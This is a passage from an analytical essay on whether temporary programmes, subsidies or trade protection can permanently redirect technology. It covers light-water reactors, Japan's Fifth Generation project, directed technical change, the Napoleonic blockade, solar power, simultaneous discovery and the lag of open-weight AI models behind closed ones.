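Light-water reactors would therefore probably have taken a large part of the American market without Rickover. They would have been less likely to take nearly the whole world market by 1975. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that a programme can change which technology is adopted, because the competing reactors differ in their fuel, their materials and the factories that supply them. But it is a single history, so it can't show how probable it was that another design would have won.

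### Other reactors return

More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors still use light water, but other designs have remained in use. Russia has run sodium-cooled power reactors for decades, and China connected a high-temperature gas-cooled plant to its grid in 2021. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) announced its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly sixty years. The permit covers four X-energy reactors at a Texas site owned by the chemicals company Dow.

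The project has a permit, but *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* (Martucci, 2026) notes that it has no operating licence and won't be complete until well into the 2030s. Dow isn't expected to make its final decision before 2028. *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, was still choosing suppliers in September 2026. Makers of light-water reactors can use existing suppliers.

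Licensing now seems to be a smaller obstacle. The NRC took less than 18 months to review the gas-cooled project and 14 months to review a small light-water reactor in Tennessee, which it also approved in 2026. The revival therefore includes the established light-water technology, so new reactors won't necessarily reduce its share.

The gas-cooled plant will supply both heat and electricity to a chemical works. High-temperature reactors suit that use better than light-water reactors do, so some industrial buyers may choose them despite light water's lead.

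The lock-in lasted about sixty years, but engineers could still return to the alternatives because the designs, the test results and some of the expertise had survived. If gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactors eventually take half the market, the Navy's influence will have faded over roughly a century. If the first plants run late and nobody orders more, as happened after Fort St Vrain, that influence will last longer.

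### The Fifth Generation project

Radar and submarine reactors are famous because they worked, so anyone who studies only famous programmes will overestimate what research programmes achieve. Gross and Sampat partly avoid this bias by counting every OSRD contract, including those for failures such as the attempt to make synthetic penicillin. Another way to reduce the bias is to study a large programme that clearly aimed to change the direction of technology and mostly failed.

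In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language, whereas earlier computers mainly calculated and stored data. They were to use many processors at once and programming languages based on formal logic. The ministry hoped Japan would lead the next era of computing instead of following American designs.

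The researchers built working machines, one of them with 512 processors, and the project trained many young computer scientists. But Japanese computer makers had little use for the results. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the ministry had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

The main problem was that the project needed special hardware while ordinary processors were improving very quickly. Manufacturers sold so many ordinary processors that they could afford to redesign them every few years, and general-purpose workstations soon made the special machines unattractive. Few programmers outside the project used its languages, so few people wrote software for them. In Arthur's terms, the ministry gave a new technology some early users after its rival's lead had passed the threshold.

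The project did affect the timing of research elsewhere. The American and British governments started large computing programmes in 1983, partly in response to it. Computers that converse in ordinary language came decades later from a different approach, neural networks running on chips first designed for video games.

More money might not have saved the Japanese project. The ministry paid for prototypes, but nobody had committed to buying the machines that were supposed to follow. In contrast, the US Navy kept ordering reactors after the first one worked, which gave manufacturers steady business before power companies were ready to buy.

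## Can temporary subsidies, taxes or protection redirect innovation for good?

Governments can also leave research to companies but change which research is profitable, by subsidising one technology, taxing its rival or keeping out foreign competitors. Few governments will keep these policies in place for centuries, so any lasting effect depends on what companies do after the measures end.

### A model of where researchers go

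Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy with a dirty and a clean technology, such as fossil fuels and renewable energy. The model also fits any other two technologies that do similar jobs. In each period, every scientist chooses one of the two to work on. A scientist who succeeds makes a machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. Later scientists can build on the improvement only if they work on the same technology.

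Three forces determine which choice pays better. A given percentage improvement adds more to an advanced machine than to a backward one, which favours the leading technology. But the leading technology's output is cheaper, so each unit earns less, which favours the lagging one. And if buyers can easily switch, most buy the cheaper output, so machines for the leading technology have a larger market.

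The balance depends on how easily one technology can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a technology whose relative price rises by 1 per cent loses about 3 per cent of its relative sales. When scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, the profit from research on the newcomer, divided by the profit from research on the established technology, is roughly

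(A(new) / A(old))^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A(new) and A(old) are the average productivities of the two technologies, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. When ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so research on the leading technology is more profitable and its lead grows. Arthur's model has the same feedback, but there buyers choose between the technologies, while here scientists do.

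### How long must a subsidy last?

Suppose an established technology is 1.5 times as productive as a newer one, and a subsidy attracts all the scientists to the newer one. The newer technology then improves by 3 per cent a year while the established one does not improve. It catches up after ln(1.5)/ln(1.03), or about 14 years. In the model, once the newer technology is equally productive or very slightly more so, scientists keep working on it without a subsidy.

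The table gives the newcomer's productivity as a share of the established technology's, if the government stops after 10 years or after 15.

| Year | Subsidy ends after 10 years | Subsidy ends after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 15 | 77% | 104% |
| 20 | 67% | 120% |
| 30 | 50% | 162% |

After ten years the newcomer is still a tenth behind, so the scientists go back to the established technology. By year 20 the original gap has returned. The established technology is also ten years behind where it would have been, because nobody worked on it while the subsidy lasted. A programme that stops too early can therefore cause a permanent delay.

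The subsidy can shrink as the newcomer catches up. With ε at 3, it has to raise the profits from research on the newcomer by about 73 per cent at the start and by about 17 per cent after ten years. Waiting makes catching up harder. If the government starts ten years later, the established technology is twice as productive by then, and the newcomer takes 24 years to catch up.

A tax on the established technology can also redirect research, but it is expensive. In one numerical example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a carbon tax used alone has to start 40 times higher than one combined with a research subsidy.

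### When one technology cannot fully replace the other

The outcome changes if the two technologies are poor substitutes. With α at one third, the dividing lines are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research after a long enough subsidy | Output of the established technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | Stays with the newcomer | Stops growing |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Stays with the newcomer | Keeps growing |
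| Below 1 | Divides between the two, as it would have anyway | Keeps growing |

In the middle case, the policy permanently redirects research, but people still use more and more of the old technology. Progress in the new technology makes the economy richer and machines cheaper, including those the old technology uses. A government worried about pollution would then need permanent regulation. Below 1, each technology needs the other, as trains need track. Research is then most profitable in whichever field is behind, so scientists would have turned to the new technology without the subsidy, which does not change which field they work in over the long run.

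Even when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, a "temporary" policy can last a very long time. When Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the best policy with ε at 10, clean inputs made up 90 per cent of production within 30 years. With ε at 3 and people who care less about the future, scientists switched to clean technology only around year 50, and the carbon tax kept rising for over 185 years.

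The permanence of the switch also depends heavily on the model's assumptions that there are only two technologies and that neither runs out of possible improvements. If a third technology overtook both, the subsidy would no longer affect what people use. The model shows how a temporary policy could have a permanent effect, but not whether real companies behave this way.

### Cars and fuel prices

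*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a 2022 review chapter, finds ample evidence that inventors respond to fuel and energy prices. In one of the most detailed tests, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 3,412 firms and individual inventors in the car industry. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they kept only those for which the applicant had filed patents in Europe, Japan and the United States.

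Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes, and each firm depends more on some markets than on others. Aghion and colleagues estimated how much each market mattered to a firm from where it had sought patents between 1965 and 1985. If two-thirds of its patents were American and one-third German, American fuel prices counted about twice as much as German ones, before adjusting for the size of each economy. The researchers then tracked the firms' patenting from 1986 to 2005.

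| Increase of 10 per cent in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | about +10% | about −6% |
| The firm's own stock of clean patents | +3% | no clear effect |
| The firm's own stock of dirty patents | +1% | +6% |
| Clean patents of other firms where its inventors work | +3% | −1% |
| Dirty patents of other firms where its inventors work | −2% | +2% |

Firms and countries therefore tend to keep doing what they already do, as the model predicts. The price effect on clean patents is less certain because it disappears under one of the alternative statistical methods. Government spending on clean transport research had no detectable effect on clean patents, but it was associated with more patents for fuel-efficient engines, which received most of the money.

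Aghion and colleagues also simulated when the world's stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock. At 2005 fuel prices, this would happen only well after 2030, but with prices 40 per cent higher it would happen in 2020. The simulated price rise is permanent, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a government raised prices with a tax and later withdrew it.

Aghion and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of how long the effect of a temporary tax would last. They assume that a stock of patents loses 20 per cent of its value each year. Suppose the tax leaves the industry with 10 per cent more clean patents than it would otherwise have had. The main estimates imply that firms would then file about 6 per cent more clean patents a year. That is too few to maintain the lead, which would fade with a half-life of about eight years. A similar lead in combustion-engine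 patents would have a half-life of nearer twelve years. One of the alternative methods implies almost 12 per cent more clean patents a year, enough for the lead to grow by itself. Aghion and colleagues prefer the main method because the alternative estimate may reflect lasting differences between firms rather than the effects of past research. The car patents are good evidence that past research influences new research, but the preferred estimates imply that this influence is too weak to make a temporary push permanent.

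### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

Testing whether temporary support has lasting effects requires a policy that ended long enough ago to see what followed. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) studies France's attempt to keep British goods out of Europe during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815. British factories spun cotton by machine far more cheaply than French ones could. Economists have long argued that a new industry in this position may need protection while it learns, a view known as the infant industry argument. Napoleon wanted to harm Britain. He did not choose cotton for its prospects, and had no wish to help an industry that had to import its raw material by sea.

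The blockade worked much better in the north than in the south, where smugglers could bring goods in through Spain and the Mediterranean. Juhász's 2015 draft reconstructs the routes from shipping lists and measures how far each French region was from London by the cheapest open route. A kilometre by sea counts as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with much larger increases in the north.

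Across the French Empire, the number of mechanical spindles grew from about 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Juhász compared 88 regions and found that the better-protected ones expanded much more. A region with a large increase in distance (at the 75th percentile) gained more spindles per head than one with a small increase (at the 25th), and the difference was about equal to the average region's spindles per head in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern.

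The difference between regions lasted after the blockade ended. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of protection led to two or three spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France's total grew from about 1 million to 3 million and then almost 5 million over the same period, so the protected regions roughly kept their share of a growing industry. Spinning machines wore out in about ten years, so firms must have replaced the original ones many times. Firms in regions with more spinning also produced more per worker in 1840, perhaps because workers and owners learned from their neighbours.

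The wider benefit did not last as long as the cotton mills. Industrial output per head was higher in the protected regions in 1860, but Juhász found no clear difference in 1896 or later.

The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) objects in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* that French protection never really ended. France banned British textiles until 1860 and then taxed them at 20 to 30 per cent. In the late 1850s, output per worker in French cotton spinning was about 40 per cent of the British level. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more than British, although French wages were over a third lower.

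The same trade barriers protected all French regions after 1815, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it does mean the study can't show whether French cotton would have survived free trade. Juhász points out that cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of French exports by 1828, so some firms could compete abroad. In a reply that Pseudoerasmus quotes, Juhász accepts that France could not match British cloth but finds it hard to see how the country would otherwise have moved to factory production so early.

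The blockade also changed where people used a technology that Britain had already invented, but it didn't lead French engineers to develop a different one. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Juhász said that the argument for protecting infant industries applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. She said these countries may now catch up faster because multinational firms can move people and technology more easily.

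### Farms and factories in the Tennessee Valley

The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop one of the country's poorest regions. The TVA built dams, roads and a navigable waterway, and sold cheap electricity. Federal money for the region fell sharply after Congress made the power system pay for itself in 1959. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) compared the region with places where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them.

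While the subsidies lasted, employment in both farming and manufacturing grew faster than in the comparison regions. After they ended, the gains in farming disappeared, as Kure's did when the Japanese navy stopped ordering ships, but manufacturing employment kept growing faster than elsewhere for decades. The likely reason is that factories benefit from having other factories nearby, whereas an extra farm does little for its neighbours and competes with them for land.

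The TVA was only partly temporary, because its dams and roads stayed in use after the subsidies ended. Kline and Moretti estimate that this infrastructure raised national manufacturing productivity enough to justify its cost. But the benefits of clustering came at the expense of other regions, because when a factory moved to Tennessee, its new neighbours gained about as much as its old ones lost. The subsidies had a lasting effect on where industry located, but the self-reinforcing part of that effect, clustering, added little to national output.

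### South Korea's heavy industries

In 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a programme to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and chemicals. The United States had withdrawn some of its troops, and Park wanted industries that could supply an army. The government gave the chosen industries cheap loans and tax breaks until Park was assassinated in 1979. His successors ended most of the programme.

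Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The chosen industries grew faster and became more competitive in export markets, and the gains continued after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited, for example from a better supply of steel.

Defence influenced the timing of South Korea's drive more than any forecast of which industries would grow, which makes the comparison between the chosen industries and the others more convincing. But the others may have grown more slowly because the loans went to the chosen industries, which would make those look better than they were. South Korea is also a famous success, while many other governments have subsidised steelworks that never became competitive.

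Korean firms, like French spinners before them, mostly learned to use foreign technology. It is easier to redirect a country towards an industry that exists elsewhere than the world towards a technology that nobody yet sells cheaply.

### Solar power

Solar power comes closer to that harder task. Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellites were the main early use. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government paid for research and bought panels in bulk, until the Reagan administration cut the budget in the 1980s. Japan began its own research programme in 1974 and subsidised panels on people's roofs from 1994 to 2005. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity.

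German demand attracted manufacturers in China, who had few customers at home at first. They borrowed heavily, often with help from local governments, and built much larger factories. When Germany cut its payments in the early 2010s, China was starting to subsidise solar power at home. Each country's support was temporary, but together they supported the industry for half a century. In the earlier example, this would be like several countries paying for the 14 years in turn, each taking over before the scientists went back.

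Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in 1976, in recent prices, and about ten cents in 2025. The price has typically fallen by around a fifth each time the world's total production has doubled. The International Renewable Energy Agency (2025), in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. The trade association SolarPower Europe (2025) counted 597 gigawatts of new panels in 2024, up from about 17 in 2010. According to the research group Ember (2025), solar supplied 8.8 per cent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025.

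New solar plants are now cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants in most places, but they are still imperfect substitutes because solar panels produce nothing at night. Acemoglu and colleagues expected renewable energy to be a close substitute for fossil fuels only if people could store and transport it efficiently, so the lasting effect of solar subsidies may depend partly on batteries.

Policy still affects how fast people build solar projects. On 1 June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing prices for new ones. Developers hurried to beat the deadline, and China's National Energy Administration reported about 93 gigawatts of new capacity in May and about 14 in June. A rush like this mostly changes when projects are built, so the drop in June doesn't show that solar power needs permanent support.

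It is hard to say how much of the fall in cost Germany caused. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attribute about 60 per cent of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to company research, larger factories and production experience, all of which growing markets encouraged. That figure covers the effects of every country's policies, not just Germany's. Gerarden (2023), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimates that subsidies to buyers raised the number of panels installed worldwide between 2010 and 2015 by 49 per cent, not counting the effect of the cost reductions they encouraged. A subsidy in one country also led to more panels being installed in others, because the same manufacturers supplied them all.

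A simple calculation gives a low estimate of Germany's share. At the end of 2012 it had about a third of the roughly 100 gigawatts of solar panels in the world. If the price falls by a fifth with each doubling of installed capacity, panels would have cost about 14 per cent more had nobody installed Germany's third. The world was installing panels so quickly by then that other countries would have made up the difference in about a year.

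The actual delay would probably have been longer, since German orders were one reason the industry was growing so fast. Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply a market that Germany had guaranteed for years ahead, and in 2010 Germany still bought over two-fifths of the world's new panels. German manufacturers gained much less. Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012.

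## Would the same technology have arrived anyway?

If other countries would soon have bought the solar panels that Germany bought, German subsidies mainly changed when solar power became cheap. Some scholars think the same is true of nearly every invention and policy, because physics and economics largely fix the course of technology. In their view, a single act can bring a development forward or delay it by a few years, but people end up with the same technology either way.

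### Simultaneous discovery

The main evidence that it would have is that people often make the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and remarked that the list could be much longer (quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor.

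In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, calling all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples" and treating those made only once as the exceptions that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many results unpublished that other scientists later discovered independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and found that inventors were close to interchangeable.

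Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, apply this reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They predict that people will invent much the same things, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and they argue that it follows quickly once its precursors exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

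Barnett and his co-authors find the same pattern in whole societies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids and officials who collected taxes. Specific features differed, but the societies developed similarly because the problems people faced often had only one efficient solution.

Government restrictions on some technologies seem to count against this argument, but Barnett and colleagues reply that restrictions last only where there is a good substitute, as coal and gas are for nuclear power. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to control strong encryption and gave up within five years. AI could in principle do any task, so Barnett and colleagues expect any country that rejects it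 to fall far behind. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that help workers, because a company can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, whereas each vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more cautious. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not stop, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*). In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) challenges sceptics to say whether they think a technology is impossible or merely far off, since something too difficult for the next fifty years might still arrive within ten thousand. He adds that development has kept going because when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others continued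 and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to change.

The conjecture doesn't cover when a capability will arrive, in what order, or who will control it. "Basic capabilities" is a broad category. Electricity from nuclear fission is presumably one, and people could have obtained it from gas-cooled reactors instead of light-water ones. Someone who accepts the conjecture can therefore still believe that the US Navy changed the direction of nuclear power. The Mechanize essay leaves little or no room for that belief, because it also makes claims about the order in which capabilities arrive and the way they are achieved.

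### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous discoveries omits those that only one person made and those that nobody made, so its length is a poor guide to how inevitable discovery is. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and over the next few decades each has one successful discoverer on average, distributed at random. Chance alone (a Poisson distribution) then gives roughly these numbers:

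| Independent discoverers | Number of discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Someone who collected only the simultaneous discoveries in this example would have 264 impressive cases, even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that these figures resemble a list of Merton's, in which 179 discoveries had two discoverers and 51 had three. For any given discoverer in the example, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody else makes the same discovery in the same period. That makes most individuals replaceable, but it falls well short of making their discoveries inevitable.

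Merton had a good answer to part of this objection. People stop looking for a discovery once they hear that someone has made it, so many discoveries with one discoverer would otherwise have had more. Cavendish's unpublished work is useful evidence because no news of it got out. Others repeated it, but sometimes much later. Cavendish had found the relation between voltage and current by 1781, and Georg Ohm, after whom it is named, published it in 1827. The discovery may well have been inevitable, but the lag was still about 46 years.

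Other inventions came long after they became possible. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It greatly sped up weaving and needed little more than wood, leather and string, yet people had been weaving for thousands of years without it. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, adds that Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

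The Aztecs knew about the wheel but put it only on toys. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The case counts against the claim that isolated societies facing similar problems reliably adopt the same solution. But neither of Drago's points proves that the Aztecs chose to do without wheeled transport, since carts may have been of little use on their terrain.

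The wheel did eventually reach Mexico. Drago objects that a theory cannot be refuted if its defenders can always allow it more time. This is a fair criticism of the Mechanize essay, which says that invention follows quickly. It matters less for Bostrom's conjecture, which sets no deadline, but for the same reason the conjecture is little help in judging what an intervention can achieve in the next century.

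### The same invention in different hands

Even when two people file for the same invention on the same day, it can matter who gets the patent. The patent office recorded Bell's telephone filing as the fifth of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent. Western Union, the telegraph company that had acquired Gray's rights, competed briefly with Bell's company but left the telephone business in 1879 after a lawsuit. Bell's company grew into AT&T, which dominated American telephony until the government broke it up in 1984.

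Without Bell, Americans would have had telephones at almost exactly the same time, but probably from a different company. Western Union might have built much the same monopoly, or it might have developed the telephone more slowly to protect its telegraph business. So an inventor may affect how people use an invention even if its counterfactual lag is zero.

Aluminium is a similar case. Hall and Héroult used the same chemistry, but Hall's company, later called Alcoa, was the only American producer of new aluminium until the Second World War, while several firms competed in Europe. The metal was the same on both continents, but why the markets differed still matters to anyone who cares about prices or about who controls a technology.

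### Has anyone held back a useful technology?

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain. They accept that nobody has developed it, but argue that clones would take decades to give a country any advantage and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

The record suggests that cloning a person was not really feasible for most of that time. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. It took until 2018 for a Chinese team to report the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. With cells from adult monkeys they got two live births, but both infants died soon afterwards. Anyone trying this with people would have had to expect many miscarriages and dead babies.

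Many countries also prohibit human reproductive cloning, and a non-binding 2005 United Nations declaration calls on governments to do so. But in 2013, researchers in Oregon legally used the technique to make human embryos as a source of stem cells. The restrictions and the stigma have stopped, or helped to stop, human reproductive cloning without stopping work on the method.

The law, the danger and the lack of demand all discouraged cloning, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the restraint. Cloning is therefore evidence that a restriction can last for decades when breaking it brings little gain, a claim the Mechanize founders could accept. It provides little evidence about whether governments could hold back something that would make them much richer or stronger.

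Nuclear weapons are a better test of that, and the result is mixed. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Yet only nine countries have them today, while Germany, Japan and others with the industry to build them do not. Treaties and American protection probably affected which countries have the weapons, though they didn't prevent the technology from existing.

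### Competition and scale

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a middle position between technological determinists and their critics. He thinks both can be right, depending mainly on the scale one looks at, although social scientists mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse.

Dafoe's mechanism is military and economic competition. Suppose many societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make a society richer or better at war. Societies that adopt them conquer others, win their trade, or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds, most surviving societies use the competitive technologies, even if nobody wanted that result and many people resisted it. Historians can therefore find real choices throughout the history of a single factory or committee, even though most of the uncompetitive choices disappear across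 continents over centuries.

On this account, an intervention is most likely to last if it selects among options that are about equally competitive. A country that refuses to build railways might lose a war because of it, but a country whose railways use a slightly different gauge won't. There was also room for choice in adopting the QWERTY keyboard and in setting the dimensions of shipping containers. By the same reasoning, an attempt to keep a powerful technology out of use through one country's laws is less likely to last.

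The room for choice also depends on how strong the competition is. The anonymous essay *Water Above the Ocean*, which largely accepts technological determinism, points out that the Amish still live without much modern technology. They can partly because they live inside a country that defends them. Bostrom notes that a world with a single highest authority would have no outside competitor, so a policy that stopped growth might never face a rival. Under such a policy, the conjecture's condition that development continues would not hold.

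Dafoe's position is more useful than either extreme, but it is easy to misuse. If we call a technology competitive only because it survived, the theory fits any outcome, so it can't predict which technology will survive. A proper test would measure the advantage first, for example by comparing the costs of two designs, and then check whether the better one spread. This is difficult with nuclear reactors, for example, because light-water reactors gained part of their advantage from being used first.

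### Why the order can matter

Suppose the conjecture is true and people will eventually develop both a dangerous technology and a defence against it. If the dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence, and each year in between carries a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. A research programme that brings the defence forward by five years cuts this risk nearly in half, to about 4.9 per cent. After ten years, the same technologies would exist with or without the programme, so a list of them would not show its effect.

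Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Ord's differential progress is a broader version of the idea. Drago argues that developing better protective technologies does not require developing more dangerous ones.

Work on a protective technology sometimes also advances the dangerous one. Researchers may need a sample of a virus to make a vaccine, and a study of how to defend a computer network can teach people how to attack one. If a programme speeds up both technologies by five years, the time between the dangerous technology's arrival and the protective one's stays the same. To shorten that time, the people in charge must also know in advance which technology is protective and which is dangerous.

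Drago's examples of successful steering are uneven. Renewable energy is a good one, because governments funded it for decades before it could compete. The moon programme is weaker, since Kantor judged that it mostly sped up existing ideas. Drago's most interesting argument is that demand for AI tools that assist workers will be strongest while most people still earn wages, so the market for these tools may be gone if full automation comes first. The tools might then stay unused, rather than just arrive late, even though people knew how to build them. The completion conjecture doesn't exclude this outcome.

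### What a counterfactual lag is worth

An invention that comes five years early has a five-year effect, unless something irreversible happens in the meantime. If such an event has a constant chance p of occurring each year, the chance that it falls within a lag of L years is

1 − (1 − p)^L

| Lag | Event has a 1% chance per year | Event has a 10% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 2.6% |
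| 5 years | 4.9% | 41% |
| 50 years | 39% | 99% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance of a lasting effect through this route, because the early invention must also change how the event turns out. If it does so one time in five, a five-year lead, with a 10 per cent chance of the event each year, has about an 8 per cent chance of leaving a lasting difference. The calculation assumes that the invention doesn't affect the date of the event. If governments always write the rules for a technology two years after it appears, inventing it five years earlier means the rules are also written five years earlier. The lead then matters only if the people in power at the earlier date are different or know less.

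The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. That gap was short but long enough for something irreversible to happen. Within a month of its test, the United States, then the only country with the weapon, had used two bombs on cities. The four-year gap probably understates how much later the bomb would have arrived without the American programme, because spies had given the Soviet team the American design and everyone knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

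Estimates of the lag in AI have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues calculate that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and the model was trained in 2022. This gap shows how quickly the first team moved once training was possible, but not how long the second team would have taken without the first. Drago believes that a few choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind modern language models and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, brought general AI decades closer. This is also a guess, and probably too high, because several well-funded groups were already working on neural networks.

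Researchers can measure how soon others match the leader. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It takes the best open model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

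How far open models lag behind depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

None of these figures measures how much later the technology would have arrived without the leaders, because the followers could learn from them. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 came from its own design work. The article treats the newer model's progress as further evidence against copying, since it came after American companies had strengthened their defences. Interconnects AI also says people overrate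 distillation, and gives more weight to the practice environments in which companies train their models.

But even a company that copied no answers would have known that the result was possible and roughly how others had reached it. Without the leading companies, the followers might have needed much longer than three months. If only one leading company had been missing, its closed rivals might have filled the gap sooner than any open model did. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their actual lead could be longer than the public one.

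## Which effects have survived an earlier technological revolution?

A lead of a few years can matter centuries later only if its effects survive the upheavals in between. The industrial revolution is the best test of this because good records exist from before and after it. Of the things that survived it, researchers have measured towns best.

### Towns at the rapids

In colonial Virginia, ocean-going ships could sail up the James River only as far as its falls. Tobacco growers further inland sent their crop downriver in small, slow boats that unloaded at the falls, so merchants gathered there, followed by financial services. The settlement became Richmond. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways let cargo pass without stopping, but Richmond kept growing even though the original reason for its location had gone.

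In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) tested whether Richmond was typical. Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland around an obstacle. Many rivers in the American South and East have their last rapids where they cross the fall line, a geological boundary that runs from New Jersey to Texas. Bleakley and Lin treated every place where a major river crosses this line as a portage site, whether or not they could find evidence of early traders there, because requiring evidence would have mainly picked out sites that grew large enough to leave records. They then compared places within the same river basin, allowing separately for any benefit of being near a river or near the fall line. The portage sites differed from the similar land on either side in that boats once had to stop there.

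In 2000, counties within 15 miles of a portage site were about two and a half times as densely populated as comparable places. When density is measured in smaller census areas, the ratio is about three. (Bleakley and Lin give lower percentages because they read differences in logarithms as percentages, which understates large gaps.) The effect is larger where more trade would have passed through. Sites with a 10 per cent larger river basin above the falls are on average about 4 per cent denser, and the smallest basins show no clear effect. The Mississippi carries so much water that it has no rapids at the fall line, and no city stands there.

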